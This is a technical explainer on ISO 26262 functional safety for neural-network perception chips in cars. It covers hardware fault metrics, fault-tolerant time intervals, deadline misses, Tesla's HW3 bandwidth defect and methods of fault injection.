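Requirements derived from a safety goal normally keep its ASIL at every level of the design. The exception is decomposition, in which two sufficiently independent elements share a requirement at lower ASILs. For example, two ASIL B elements can together meet an ASIL D requirement. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, regards decomposition as the way to use existing driving chips, which do not meet the highest level for random hardware faults on their own. His design runs the driving software on two computers and compares the results.

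Werling and colleagues found they could not use decomposition for perception. Their example has separate camera, lidar and radar channels, and the car brakes if two of the three report an obstacle. The standard allows a lower ASIL for a channel only if that channel can meet the original requirement alone. A perception channel sometimes misses an obstacle even when its chip works perfectly, so it fails this condition, and all three channels keep the original ASIL.

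This seems needlessly strict for random hardware faults. If two computers run the same deterministic software on the same input, a difference between their results reveals a fault, however imperfect the network is. The objection does apply to the network's own mistakes, which both computers would repeat. Either way, decomposition does not relax the targets for random hardware failures, which still apply to the safety goal as a whole.

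### The hardware metrics

To check those targets, engineers sort the hardware's failure rate by what each fault can do. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a single-point fault as one that occurs in a part without a safety mechanism and leads directly to a violation of the goal. A residual fault is in a part that has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism misses it. A latent fault does no harm alone and goes unnoticed until a second fault occurs. For example, a defect in the error-correcting circuit matters only when a memory bit flips.

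The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate λ that is neither single-point nor residual:

SPFM = 1 − (λ_single + λ_residual) / λ_total.

The latent fault metric (LFM) is the share of the remaining rate that is not latent:

LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ_total − λ_single − λ_residual).

Both are ratios. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is an absolute rate. The 2018 edition defines it as an "average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime of the item", as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) notes. When failures are rare, it is approximately

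PMHF = λ_single + λ_residual + λ_multiple,

where λ_multiple is the rate of violations that need more than one fault.

| Metric | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | no target | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | no target | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | no target | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The PMHF target is required for ASIL C and D but only recommended for ASIL B, according to In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*. For the fleet of a million cars in the earlier FIT example, 10 FIT corresponds to four violations of the goal a year. This limit covers sensors, computers and brake electronics together, so the perception chip may be allotted only 1 or 2 FIT.

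An invented example shows why the standard needs both the ratios and the absolute rate. Suppose the safety-related circuits of a chip have a failure rate of 1,000 FIT. Faults that could violate the safety goal on their own account for 600 FIT, and safety mechanisms catch 99% of them. That leaves 6 FIT of residual faults, so the SPFM is 99.4%. Another 50 FIT are latent, so the LFM is 95%. If every latent fault disabled all the safety mechanisms, double faults would add about 0.15 FIT over a life of 10,000 hours. The PMHF is then just over 6 FIT, and the chip meets all three ASIL D targets.

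If the chip were ten times larger, with the same mix of faults and the same safety mechanisms, the SPFM and LFM would not change, but the residual faults would rise to 60 FIT. Double faults would rise a hundredfold to 15 FIT, because both the latent faults and the faults they would expose would be ten times more frequent. The PMHF would then be 75 FIT, which exceeds the limit. Large accelerators therefore need better safety mechanisms than small controllers to reach the same absolute failure rate.

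When a design relies on redundancy, a single fault should have no effect, so multiple faults matter more. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) calculates failure rates for several ways of distributing an ASIL D guidance system over hardware. Its fault trees trace which combinations and sequences of failures lead to a violation.

### How a neural accelerator meets a coverage target

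A safety mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it catches. In *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, Likhopoy, Park and colleagues report how engineers at Samsung and Siemens worked towards 90% coverage, the ASIL B level, for a neural processing unit that contributes to "safe video sensing". The engineers planned for 91.21% to allow for a sampling error of 1.21 percentage points.

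The main mechanism is a self-test, in which the unit processes known data and compares the result with a stored reference. The engineers weighted each block's expected coverage by its share of the failure rate. Two processing blocks account for 63% of the rate and have an expected coverage of 96%. The control block has an expected coverage of 60% but contributes only 2% of the rate. The weighted average is 91.4%, barely above the plan.

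This average is a poor guide to how dangerous the missed faults are, because it gives equally frequent faults the same weight, whether a control fault sends the wrong image data to every layer or a fault affects one low-order bit. The tests also covered only permanent stuck-at faults. A self-test can find a stuck bit the next time it runs, but it usually cannot find a transient error that has already passed through the network and disappeared. Coverage figures for permanent and transient faults are therefore not interchangeable.

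### From raw faults to violations of the goal

For a perception chip, four quantities link the raw failure rate to the rate that counts against the target:

residual rate = raw rate × corruption probability × violation probability × undetected share.

The raw rate is the rate of faults in the chip before any masking or protection. Nabil, Saied and colleagues explain in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* that engineers can estimate it from formulas that use quantities such as the transistor count. The corruption probability is the network's vulnerability to these faults. The violation probability is the chance that a changed output would make the driving function violate its safety goal. The undetected share is the fraction of those dangerous outputs that no safety mechanism catches in time.

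With invented figures, the calculation is

10,000 FIT × 1% × 10% × 10% = 1 FIT.

Of the 10,000 FIT of faults, 100 FIT corrupt the output, 10 FIT would violate the goal, and 1 FIT remains after detection. This would be within an ASIL D allowance of 10 FIT and leave 9 FIT for the other components. Radiation tests and fault injection can provide measurements to replace some of the invented figures.

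Each probability must refer only to the faults that remain from the step before. For example, a plausibility check might catch 90% of all corrupted outputs, mainly because many contain absurd values. If the dangerous outputs, such as an object list with one pedestrian missing, look more plausible, the check might catch only half of them, and the residual rate would be 5 FIT instead of 1. The calculation also needs a separate line for each kind of fault, because a transient error in one frame and a stuck memory bit will have different probabilities at every step.

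Chip research usually covers the raw rate and the corruption probability. *Thales* (2022), for example, converts the raw rates of different storage cells into probabilities of errors at specific places in a neural network, then calculates the network's average accuracy under those errors. The early part of the calculation then takes much less computation, but accuracy cannot replace the violation probability.

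The violation probability depends on the driving function, so each safety goal needs its own calculation and has its own target. A chip maker who publishes a single residual rate for a perception accelerator must have either assumed some driving function or set the violation probability to 100%. With the invented figures, a probability of 100% would give 10 FIT, the whole ASIL D allowance.

### Counting rare situations twice

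Lowering the violation probability because dangerous situations are rare would count that rarity twice. A missed pedestrian is harmless when there is no need to brake, and a car rarely needs to brake hard for a pedestrian, but the hazard analysis has already taken this into account through exposure. Ansys quotes the definition of exposure as the state of being in a situation that can be hazardous if it coincides with the failure. A rare situation has therefore already received a low exposure grade, which led to a lower ASIL and a looser target.

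The mistake is easy to make because ISO 26262 never calculates an expected rate of harm. *Risk Management Core* observes that its treatment of risk is implicit. Werling and colleagues calculate the rate explicitly, so their example of the partly blocked lane shows how much double counting could matter. They use the formula

injury rate = situation rate × *p*_behaviour × *p*_collision × *p*_injury,

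where *p*_behaviour is the probability that the system fails to react. The situation arises 0.02 times an hour, a system that does not react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. Their budget is one death per billion hours, so the system may fail to react in at most 5 out of 10 million encounters. They chose these figures for clarity and not for realism.

Suppose a hardware fault silently blinds this system until the next restart, half an hour later on average. About 1% of these blind periods would include a partly blocked lane. By this calculation, the rate of blinding faults must then be at most 1,000 FIT, even if nothing else goes wrong.

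The ISO rating gives a different recommended limit of 100 FIT, because the situation is rare (E2) and the hazard is therefore ASIL B. If engineers apply this limit to all blinding faults, they stay well within the budget. If they count only the 1% of faults that coincide with a blocked lane, the same limit allows 10,000 FIT of blinding faults. Expected deaths would then be ten times the budget, because the engineers used the rarity of the situation twice, to lower the ASIL from D to B and to reduce the number of faults they counted.

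Engineers could defend counting only the faults that coincide with a blocked lane, because the PMHF concerns violations of the safety goal, and a car cannot violate "avoid a collision with a partly blocking vehicle" when no such vehicle is there. They should then at least rate the hazard as if the situation were always present, which gives E4, ASIL D and a limit of 10 FIT. If 1% of the blinding faults count, this limit permits 1,000 FIT of them, the same as the explicit calculation. The exact match is a coincidence, but the method counts the situation's rarity only once. An assessor might still reject it, since exposure belongs in the hazard rating.

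The safer practice is to calculate the violation probability within the situation that determined the ASIL. Engineers can then lower the probability to account for a tracker that bridges a missing frame, a radar that still detects the pedestrian, or an error that makes the car more cautious, but not for the chance that no pedestrian is present. If they believe the situation is rarer than the exposure grade implies, they should collect evidence and change the grade.

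Low exposure alone can also distort the rating. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) analyses evasive manoeuvres for emergencies. Because these emergencies are so rare, some hazards are rated ASIL A or QM, even though the function exists to handle rare events. The paper concludes that the ordinary ASIL procedure cannot determine the safety goals for such a function. Discounting for rarity again in the failure-rate calculation would make the distortion worse.

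### Rating a chip before its vehicle exists

A company that designs a driving chip usually does not know which cars will use it. ISO 26262 allows the company to develop the chip as a safety element out of context (SEooC). The company assumes safety requirements, an ASIL and a surrounding system, and designs the chip to match. It delivers the chip with a safety manual, an analysis of failure modes and their coverage, and a list of assumptions of use. The assumptions might be that an external circuit monitors the chip, that the software runs a self-test at every start, or that the car responds to an error signal within a certain time.

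The company that builds the chip into a controller must then confirm that the assumptions hold. China's new mandatory standards for driver assistance and automated driving have made this a commercial issue, because approval includes a review of the safety documents. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026), an article from China Automotive News, describes two common disputes between chip makers and their customers, based on accounts from the safety team at the chip maker Novosense.

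A dispute can arise when a chip maker declares a chip suitable for up to ASIL C and a customer uses it in an ASIL D controller. The chip maker says that this is outside the permitted use, while the customer says that the limits were unclear. Novosense's team considers such a use possible if the customer decomposes the requirement or adds equivalent safety mechanisms, and supplies the evidence for them.

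The other dispute arises when customers treat the chip's SPFM and LFM as results for the whole system. In Novosense's example, the safety manual assumes an external watchdog, a separate circuit that raises an alarm if the chip stops responding. The customer instead uses the chip's internal watchdog, or switches off program sequence monitoring. The published metrics then no longer apply, even though the chip is unchanged.

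In the earlier invented example of a 1,000 FIT chip, safety mechanisms caught 99% of the 600 FIT of dangerous faults. Suppose that 100 of those 600 FIT make the chip hang and that only the external watchdog can catch them. Without the watchdog, the residual rate rises from 6 to 105 FIT and the SPFM drops from 99.4% to 89.5%, so a chip that met the ASIL D targets misses even the 90% target for ASIL B.

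Novosense's team divides the burden of proof among three parties. The chip maker shows that the chip meets its ASIL under the stated assumptions. The controller supplier shows that it has integrated the chip correctly and that the assumptions hold in the real system. The car maker shows that the vehicle meets its safety goals. The team recommends using a development interface agreement, a contract document that ISO 26262 provides for, to record who delivers and who confirms each item. Novosense sells chips, so it has an interest in having its customers confirm the assumptions. But the division follows from the SEooC method, because a chip maker cannot verify a watchdog on a circuit board it has never seen.

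Road tests are a poor substitute for this confirmation because they cannot adequately reproduce single-point and latent faults inside a chip, according to Xi Wenxia, a chip safety specialist interviewed for the same article. Xi recommends checking each assumption against the actual system and, where necessary, injecting faults to see whether the safety mechanisms work there.

Assumptions about timing need the same attention. Likhopoy and colleagues note that a fault in a cache may slow the accelerator without changing its results, and that engineers generally consider the accelerator safe in this case. They rely on tests of the whole system to catch the slowdown if performance matters. It matters in a car that has to brake within a deadline, so the integrator has to test for a fault that the chip's analysis has classified as safe.

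## How long a wrong or late output can be tolerated

A fault that only slows a hardware accelerator may be harmless in a car park but dangerous on a motorway, because the driving function has less time to react at higher speed. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within this interval, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains. Since the interval is a minimum, engineers have to assume that the fault occurs at the worst moment, for example just as a pedestrian steps into the road.

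### The time budget

Detection time runs from the fault until a safety mechanism notices it. Reaction time runs from then until the vehicle is in a safe state. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the condition that both must meet together:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose the vehicle can tolerate a fault for 500 milliseconds, a self-test runs every 400 milliseconds, and the reaction takes 150 milliseconds. On average, a fault goes undetected for 200 milliseconds, so the vehicle reaches its safe state 350 milliseconds after the fault occurs. But a fault that occurs just after a test goes undetected for the full 400 milliseconds, and the total of 550 exceeds the limit. The test therefore has to run more often, even if it detects every fault.

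Each safety goal needs its own interval for how long a wrong output can be tolerated, as in the goals that *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists for driving systems with a backup. If the system misses an obstacle, it may have several seconds to correct the error. A phantom obstacle becomes dangerous as soon as the car brakes hard, so a safety mechanism has to detect it before the brakes act.

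ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval and divide it among the parts of the system, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) finds that the standard gives very little guidance on how. The end of the interval, when the hazardous event begins, is harder to define, and *Process Improvements* notes that engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to identify it.

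### An object 60 metres ahead

An example shows how much the interval depends on speed. Suppose a car approaches a stationary object that first becomes visible at 60 metres. The brakes can slow the car at 9 m/s², a good value for a dry road, and the camera delivers 30 frames a second. Delays unrelated to the fault total 0.4 seconds. The Sony Honda computer described earlier needs about 0.3 seconds from the camera shutter to the finished plan, which would leave 0.1 seconds for the brakes to respond.

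A hardware fault now makes the network miss the object from the first frame onwards. The car avoids a collision if the distances it covers during the miss, the other delays and the braking add up to no more than 60 metres:

*v* × *t*_miss + *v* × *t*_delay + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*,

where *v* is the speed, *a* the braking deceleration and *d* the distance at which the object becomes visible. The longest tolerable miss is therefore

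*t*_miss = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*) − *t*_delay.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), this gives 4.3 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 3.1 seconds. At 100 km/h, it gives 2.16 − 1.54 − 0.40 = 0.22 seconds.

| Speed | Braking distance | Longest tolerable miss | Whole frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 6.3 s | 190 |
| 50 km/h | 11 m | 3.1 s | 94 |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 1.1 s | 31 |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 0.2 s | 6 |

Above about 106 km/h, the car cannot stop in time even if the network reports the object in the first frame. Exceeding the limit even slightly is serious, because if the miss at 100 km/h lasts half a second, the car hits the object at about 43 km/h. The Sony Honda computer starts a pass on only every third camera frame, so it would process just two of the six frames.

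Slowing down is an effective response to a recurring fault. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) suggests a lower driving speed as a possible safe state when faults occur so often that the car might not brake in time.

The example also shows why the end of the interval is debatable. At 100 km/h, an unbraked car reaches the object after 2.2 seconds, but full braking prevents the crash only if it starts within 0.6 seconds. If engineers treat the crash itself as the hazardous event, they might accept a mechanism that detects the fault after 1.5 seconds and applies the brakes 0.4 seconds later, even though braking at 1.9 seconds is too late to prevent the crash. It is safer to end the interval at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash.

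The formula leaves out several things that can change how long a miss is tolerable. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the braking distance from 100 km/h is 77 metres, so no miss is tolerable. If the object is moving towards the car, the gap closes faster. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian even with fault-free chips, because it needs 16 metres to stop. A longer miss may be tolerable if the car can swerve or its radar detects what the camera network misses. The formula also leaves out the traffic behind, which full braking can endanger.

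The miss may also begin later. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², would start to brake about 32 metres before the object. If the object disappears from the output at that point, the tolerable miss is 1.1 seconds instead of 3.1. The figures in the table therefore apply only to a miss that starts when the object comes into view, and the fault-tolerant time interval for the safety goal may be shorter.

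*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes the same problem for a monitor that checks a network running at 10 frames a second. If the monitor takes too long to detect that the network is missing an object, even full braking comes too late. In the paper's example, a monitor that needs three frames to produce a result would be fast enough at 50 km/h but too slow at 100 km/h.

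### How a tracker bridges gaps, and when it fails

A tracker usually sits between the perception network and the planner. It keeps a list of known objects with their positions and velocities, predicts where each should be in the next frame, and matches these predictions with the new detections. If a known object has no match, the tracker keeps using its predicted position for a limited number of frames, so missing an object in a single frame hardly affects the planner.

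The tracker reports a new object only after detecting it in several frames, so a false detection that lasts one frame never reaches the planner. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022), a model of how fast a car needs to process its camera images, assumes that this confirmation takes five frames.

Both filters work only if errors are brief. If a persistent fault hides a known object, the tracker eventually stops predicting the object's position and deletes its track. If the object comes into view only after the fault has occurred, the tracker has no earlier detection to extrapolate from. A false detection that appears in the same place for five frames passes the confirmation check, and the planner then treats it as a real car.

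Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a corrupted weight that creates a ghost in one frame may well create it in the next four. Requiring a detection to appear in five frames in a row would then not filter out the ghost. If one frame in 100 contained a ghost at a particular place and the errors were independent, five in a row would occur only about once in ten billion attempts. Experiments that hold a memory bit at a wrong value throughout a video can measure how often ghosts persist across frames.

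If the tracker has no record of the object, it also needs four more frames after the first detection, or 133 milliseconds, to confirm it. Unless the 0.4 seconds in the example already include this wait, the tolerable miss at 100 km/h falls from six frames to two. Requiring more frames for confirmation would block more ghosts but further delay the response to real obstacles. Letting the tracker predict for longer without new detections would bridge longer gaps, but would also make it track a confirmed ghost for longer after the network stopped reporting it.

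### Correct outputs that arrive late

A hardware fault can also delay an output without changing any value in it. Buttazzo (2024) points out in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems* that a correct prediction could make a self-driving car's system fail if it comes too late. At 100 km/h, the car moves 2.8 metres during a 100-millisecond delay, so the reported distances to stationary objects ahead are too long by that amount unless the software corrects for the delay.

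The simplest response to a detected error is to repeat the calculation. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), a paper on processors for spacecraft, explains that the time lost depends on when the fault occurs. A fault near the end forces the processor to repeat almost the whole calculation, and the average loss is half the running time.

A car may not have time to rerun the network after an error. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) compares a frame interval of 33 milliseconds with the 25.5 milliseconds that YOLOv5, an object detector from 2020, needed for one image. With only 7.5 milliseconds to spare, a full restart meets the deadline only if the error is detected in the first 29% of the run. Missing one frame is usually tolerable because the tracker can fill the gap. A permanent fault is worse because it can trigger a retry at every attempt,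 which would keep the network from ever delivering a result.

Software that runs only when new data arrives may not detect that another program has hung. *Maxwait* (2026) describes an emergency braking program that avoids this problem. A timer starts the braking code whether or not the lidar and radar data have arrived, and the code waits for missing data only up to a fixed limit before a fault handler takes over. This works even if the connection between the computers fails completely, as long as the computer running the braking code still works.

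Detecting the hang takes up only part of the tolerable interval. If the perception computer then needs two seconds to restart, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres without perception. A restart alone is fast enough for a slow van in a depot, but a driverless car on a motorway needs a backup that takes over within the interval.

If a fault reduces memory bandwidth too far, the accelerator has to wait for its weights. The weights can still be correct, so error-correcting memory does not detect the problem. Unlike a retry, this delay affects every frame until someone repairs the hardware or the software reduces the amount of data it fetches.

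### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a network has a deadline of 100 milliseconds and normally takes 60, but one pass in 1,000 takes 500. At ten passes a second, a half-second gap occurs every 100 seconds on average, even though the mean time of 60.4 milliseconds is well within the deadline.

Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, measured how much processing time can vary without any hardware fault. They ran three networks on one graphics processor, one to detect objects, one to detect lanes and one to segment the image by surface type, and fed them recorded road scenes at 30 frames a second. The time from an image to the combined result ranged from 432 to 2,072 milliseconds. In a preliminary test, the combined delay was much larger than the variation in any single network would explain. Some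 of the software was still processing outdated frames, many of them 10 to 15 frames behind.

Traditional real-time engineering guards against such gaps by designing for the longest time a program could take. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that this is difficult on modern chips because caches and layered memories make running times vary widely, with rare but very long delays. Engineers struggle to find the true maximum, and a cautious estimate leaves most of the computer idle most of the time.

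*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the probability that a program takes longer than a given time, with the limit based on the failure rate that the safety goal allows. At ten passes a second, a network makes 36,000 passes an hour. If a single late pass could violate an ASIL D goal, a limit of 10 FIT would allow only one late pass in 3.6 trillion, which no test drive could confirm. If the goal is at risk only after three late passes in a row, and passes are late independently of one another, a rate of one late pass in about 15,000 is low enough, and engineers could check that in a few days of driving.

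Hardware faults undermine this argument in the same way they undermine the tracker. A memory fault that slows one pass will probably slow the next, so three late passes in a row are no longer a rare coincidence. Engineers have to estimate the rate of such faults separately. The same paper also calls for software that recognises a likely deadline miss while the program is running, early enough to start a safe response. For example, a network that has finished only half its layers after 80 of its 100 milliseconds will almost certainly be late.

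### When a critical network waits for a less critical one

A network can miss its deadline even when its own calculation runs at full speed. Buttazzo explains that AI software and accelerators were designed for applications in which timing hardly matters, so they normally run each network to completion without interruption. If a critical network becomes ready just after a less critical one has started, it has to wait for the other to finish, a problem real-time engineers call priority inversion.

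Suppose a traffic-sign reader that takes 60 milliseconds has just started when a new image arrives for the pedestrian detector, which takes 30. The detector has to wait for the reader, so it finishes after almost 90 milliseconds. If the accelerator could switch networks after every 10 milliseconds of work, the detector would finish within 40. Buttazzo introduces a method that allows this kind of switching by breaking a network into stages of several layers and letting more urgent work start between them. The method also uses lidar to find the nearest objects and first processes the parts of the camera image that contain them.

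Splitting a network into stages does not help if the hardware hangs within a stage. If this happens while the traffic-sign reader is running, the pedestrian detector has to wait until another mechanism stops the reader. A hardware fault that affects a network with no safety goal of its own can therefore violate the safety goal of another driving function, so a criticality analysis has to include every network that shares the accelerator.

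### Missed deadlines in a bend and on a straight road

Xu and colleagues describe two common policies for when a new command does not arrive in time. The controller can hold the last command or set the command to zero. Neither is always safe. During emergency braking, a zero command would release the brakes, while holding the last command would keep the car braking after the obstacle had moved away.

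On a straight road, holding the last steering command does little harm, because the next command would have been almost the same. Now suppose the commands stop just as the car enters a bend that requires a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². The car continues almost straight ahead, and its distance from the intended path after *t* seconds is roughly

½ × 2 × *t*² metres.

At ten commands a second, one missed command causes an error of 1 centimetre, while ten misses in a row cause an error of 1 metre, enough to take many cars out of their lane. Ten isolated misses would do far less harm because the controller could correct each small error before the next. Xu and colleagues therefore measure safety by how far the vehicle strays from its ideal path. A controller that eventually returns the car to its lane counts as stable in control theory, even if the car swerves into oncoming traffic first.

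The same reasoning leads to deadlines that permit some misses. One type of rule requires at least *m* of every *k* passes to finish on time. Another allows no more than *m* misses in a row. The second fits the bend example better, because a rule requiring 90 of every 100 passes to be on time would still allow ten consecutive misses.

The scheduler also needs a rule for calculations that overrun. It can kill the calculation and start on the next frame, or let it finish and skip a frame. If only one calculation is slow, killing it gets the system back to fresh data sooner. But if a hardware fault makes every calculation take one and a half times the permitted period, killing each one produces no output, while skipping frames still delivers a result every second period.

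Missing frames also affect perception unevenly. When Liu and colleagues reduced one recording from 30 to 5 frames a second, detection degraded most during sharp steering and when pedestrians were walking nearby. In both cases the image changed quickly, so boxes from the last processed frame no longer matched the objects. This fits Yuan and Kurdahi's earlier finding that their driving computer tolerated lost frames much better when following a vehicle than when overtaking.

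### Working out the required rate from the scene

If the tolerable delay depends on the scene, the car can calculate it while driving. Hsiao and colleagues designed their model to do this. For each nearby road user, it predicts a path and applies a more general form of the 60-metre calculation. The distance the car covers while reacting and braking must be no more than 90% of the available gap, and the car must end up slower than the road user in front.

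The model starts with a processing time of one second per frame and shortens it in steps of 33 milliseconds until both conditions hold. The limit for each camera depends on the most urgent road user in its view. If the limit is 167 milliseconds, the system must process six frames a second from that camera.

To test the model, Hsiao and colleagues ran NVIDIA's driving software through nine simulated scenarios at rates from 1 to 30 frames a second and recorded the lowest rate that avoided a collision. Five of the scenarios show that the car's speed alone is a poor guide to the frame rate it needs.

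| Scenario | Speed | Lowest safe rate, frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Car 50 m ahead brakes to a stop | 70 mph | below 1 |
| Car cuts in ahead | 70 mph | below 1 |
| Car cuts in at close range | 60 mph | 3 |
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle | 20 mph | 2 |
| The same, at higher speed | 40 mph | 6 |

The model's estimates were higher than the lowest safe rate in every scenario, so they were conservative. The three cameras together never needed more than 36% of the frames that a system running at 30 frames a second would process. In these scenarios, a fault that halved the processing rate would not have caused a collision by itself.

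The calculation can also serve as an alarm. If the actual rate falls below the required one, the car can activate a backup, shift computing power to the front camera from a side camera with little activity in view, or switch off non-essential functions such as infotainment. However, the calculation includes only road users that the network has detected, so the alarm can catch late outputs but not a fault that makes the network miss an object. If a fault removes a pedestrian from the object list, the calculated rate may fall when the car needs a higher one. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects to future work.

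PP-DNN, a system by Liu and colleagues, selects a frame for processing if it differs enough from the previous one, the tracker has lost objects, the traffic situation requires it or too much time has passed. It also drops frames for any network that has fallen too far behind. With a budget of 200 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, the limit on this lag is six frames. A predictor covers the skipped frames by moving the known objects along their tracked paths.

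The share of frames with a combined result rose from 8.6% to 62.5% on one dataset, and the longest delay fell from 2,072 to 666 milliseconds. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures for the original system conflict. Its reported average delay of 1,989 milliseconds cannot be right if 99% of its delays were below 815 milliseconds, as another figure indicates. The improved maximum is still more than three times the 200-millisecond budget. Most of the additional results are predictions. The object detector processed only 459 of the 2,629 images, and a prediction cannot include a pedestrian who appeared after the last processed frame.

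### Tesla's HW3 computer

Low memory bandwidth became a public issue in December 2026, when Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company's HW3 driving computer has a hardware defect. watson's *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu* puts the number of affected cars at about four million. Dressler (2026) reports in *Tesla* that Musk blamed an on-chip network controller based on another company's design. HW3 was supposed to have a third of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, but effectively has an eighth.

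Tesla had stated 68 gigabytes a second for each HW3 chip and 224 for AI4. Musk's ratio of one eighth would put HW3 at 28, about 40% of its stated figure, though this is a calculation and not a measurement. Electrek (2026) had already reported the ratio in April, but the explanation was new. Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than expected, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the problem.

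The defect is a design fault rather than a random failure in individual cars, so a FIT rate cannot describe it. Musk's statement does not imply a link between the defect and any crash, and none of these reports mentions one.

The defect only partly explains why these cars cannot drive themselves. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that Musk had already acknowledged in April that HW3 was inadequate for unsupervised driving. But Dressler notes that cars with the faster AI4 computer still need a supervising driver.

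If a hypothetical network has to move 1 gigabyte of data for each frame, the transfer takes 15 milliseconds at 68 gigabytes a second and 36 milliseconds at 28 gigabytes a second. Frames arrive every 33 milliseconds, so at the lower bandwidth the network falls behind even if the processor's arithmetic units are fast enough.

Developers who know the real bandwidth can avoid this by using a smaller network. Tesla runs a reduced version of its driving software, v14 Lite, on HW3 cars and version 15 on AI4 cars. If a random fault cut the bandwidth by the same amount during a drive, the software would still be sized for the full bandwidth. Its outputs would start to arrive late, without warning unless something monitored their timing.

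## From a physical fault to a wrong network output

A chip fault can delay an output or make it wrong. The earlier failure-rate calculation assumed that 1% of the faults in a perception chip corrupt the network's output. That figure was invented, but engineers can measure the real one using fault injection. They deliberately introduce a fault into a chip, a simulation or a program, and compare the output with that of a fault-free run on the same input. They repeat this many times with randomly chosen faults, and use the share of runs with a different output to estimate the corruption probability.

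The estimate depends on where the fault enters. Flipping a bit directly in a weight changes a number in the network, so it leaves out circuit faults, which can vanish before they affect any number.

### Five ways to inject a fault

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | The whole exposed chip, including crashes | The place where the fault occurred; ageing and manufacturing defects | A finished chip and an irradiation facility |
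| Circuit simulation | Registers, control signals and timing | Everything outside the simulated circuit | The chip's design files and a lot of computing time |
| Instruction level | Registers and arithmetic results of a running program, including crashes | Most control circuits | A processor that can run the program |
| Software level | Wrong weights and intermediate values | Masking in hardware, control faults, most crashes | Only the network |
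| Mixed levels | Circuit detail for the calculation that the fault hits | Circuits outside the simulated part | The network and a model of the circuit |

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) describe beam tests in *TreeFI* as highly realistic but costly and hard to repeat. A beam test measures the raw fault rate and the corruption probability in a single step. Suppose a chip produces 100 wrong outputs while 100 billion neutrons pass through each square centimetre. At sea level, about 13 energetic neutrons arrive per square centimetre each hour, so the chip would produce about 13 wrong outputs per billion hours, or 13 FIT.

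Circuit simulation usually works at the register-transfer level, which describes a chip as registers and the logic between them. It gives the most detail about where a fault goes, but it is very slow. *Thales* reports that, for one small convolution layer, testing a flip in each bit of each register at each clock cycle took 2.6 billion simulations and 216,000 processor hours, or about 25 years on a single processor. Nabil and colleagues ran the accelerator's circuit on a hardware emulator and the rest of the computer as ordinary software, which was 1,000 times faster than simulating the whole chip.

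Instruction-level tools change the program's machine instructions so that a register or an arithmetic unit delivers a wrong value. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested 12,032 permanent faults this way on one graphics card in about 96 hours. Their software-level tests took only about 3 hours, partly because they ran on a cluster of more powerful processors.

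Software-level injection flips bits in the weights or intermediate values while the network runs in a standard framework such as PyTorch. It is the most common method because it works on any computer, even before the chip exists.

### Where faults disappear

A particle that strikes a logic gate causes a brief voltage pulse. The pulse matters only if a register captures it when the clock ticks, so most studies ignore such faults. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, argue that ignoring them now overestimates reliability, because lower voltages and faster clocks have made captured pulses more common.

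A wrong value in a register can be harmless, because a wrong weight multiplied by zero still gives the correct product. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. The grid had eight columns, and the weights moved from left to right. Faults in the weight registers of the first column changed the layer's output about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% in the last column. A wrong weight in the first column is used in up to eight multiplications, so it is less likely to be multiplied only by zeros.

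More faults disappear inside the network. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) reports that these two operations stopped 84% of faults from reaching the last layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Only about 5.5% of the faults that got through changed the top-ranked class.

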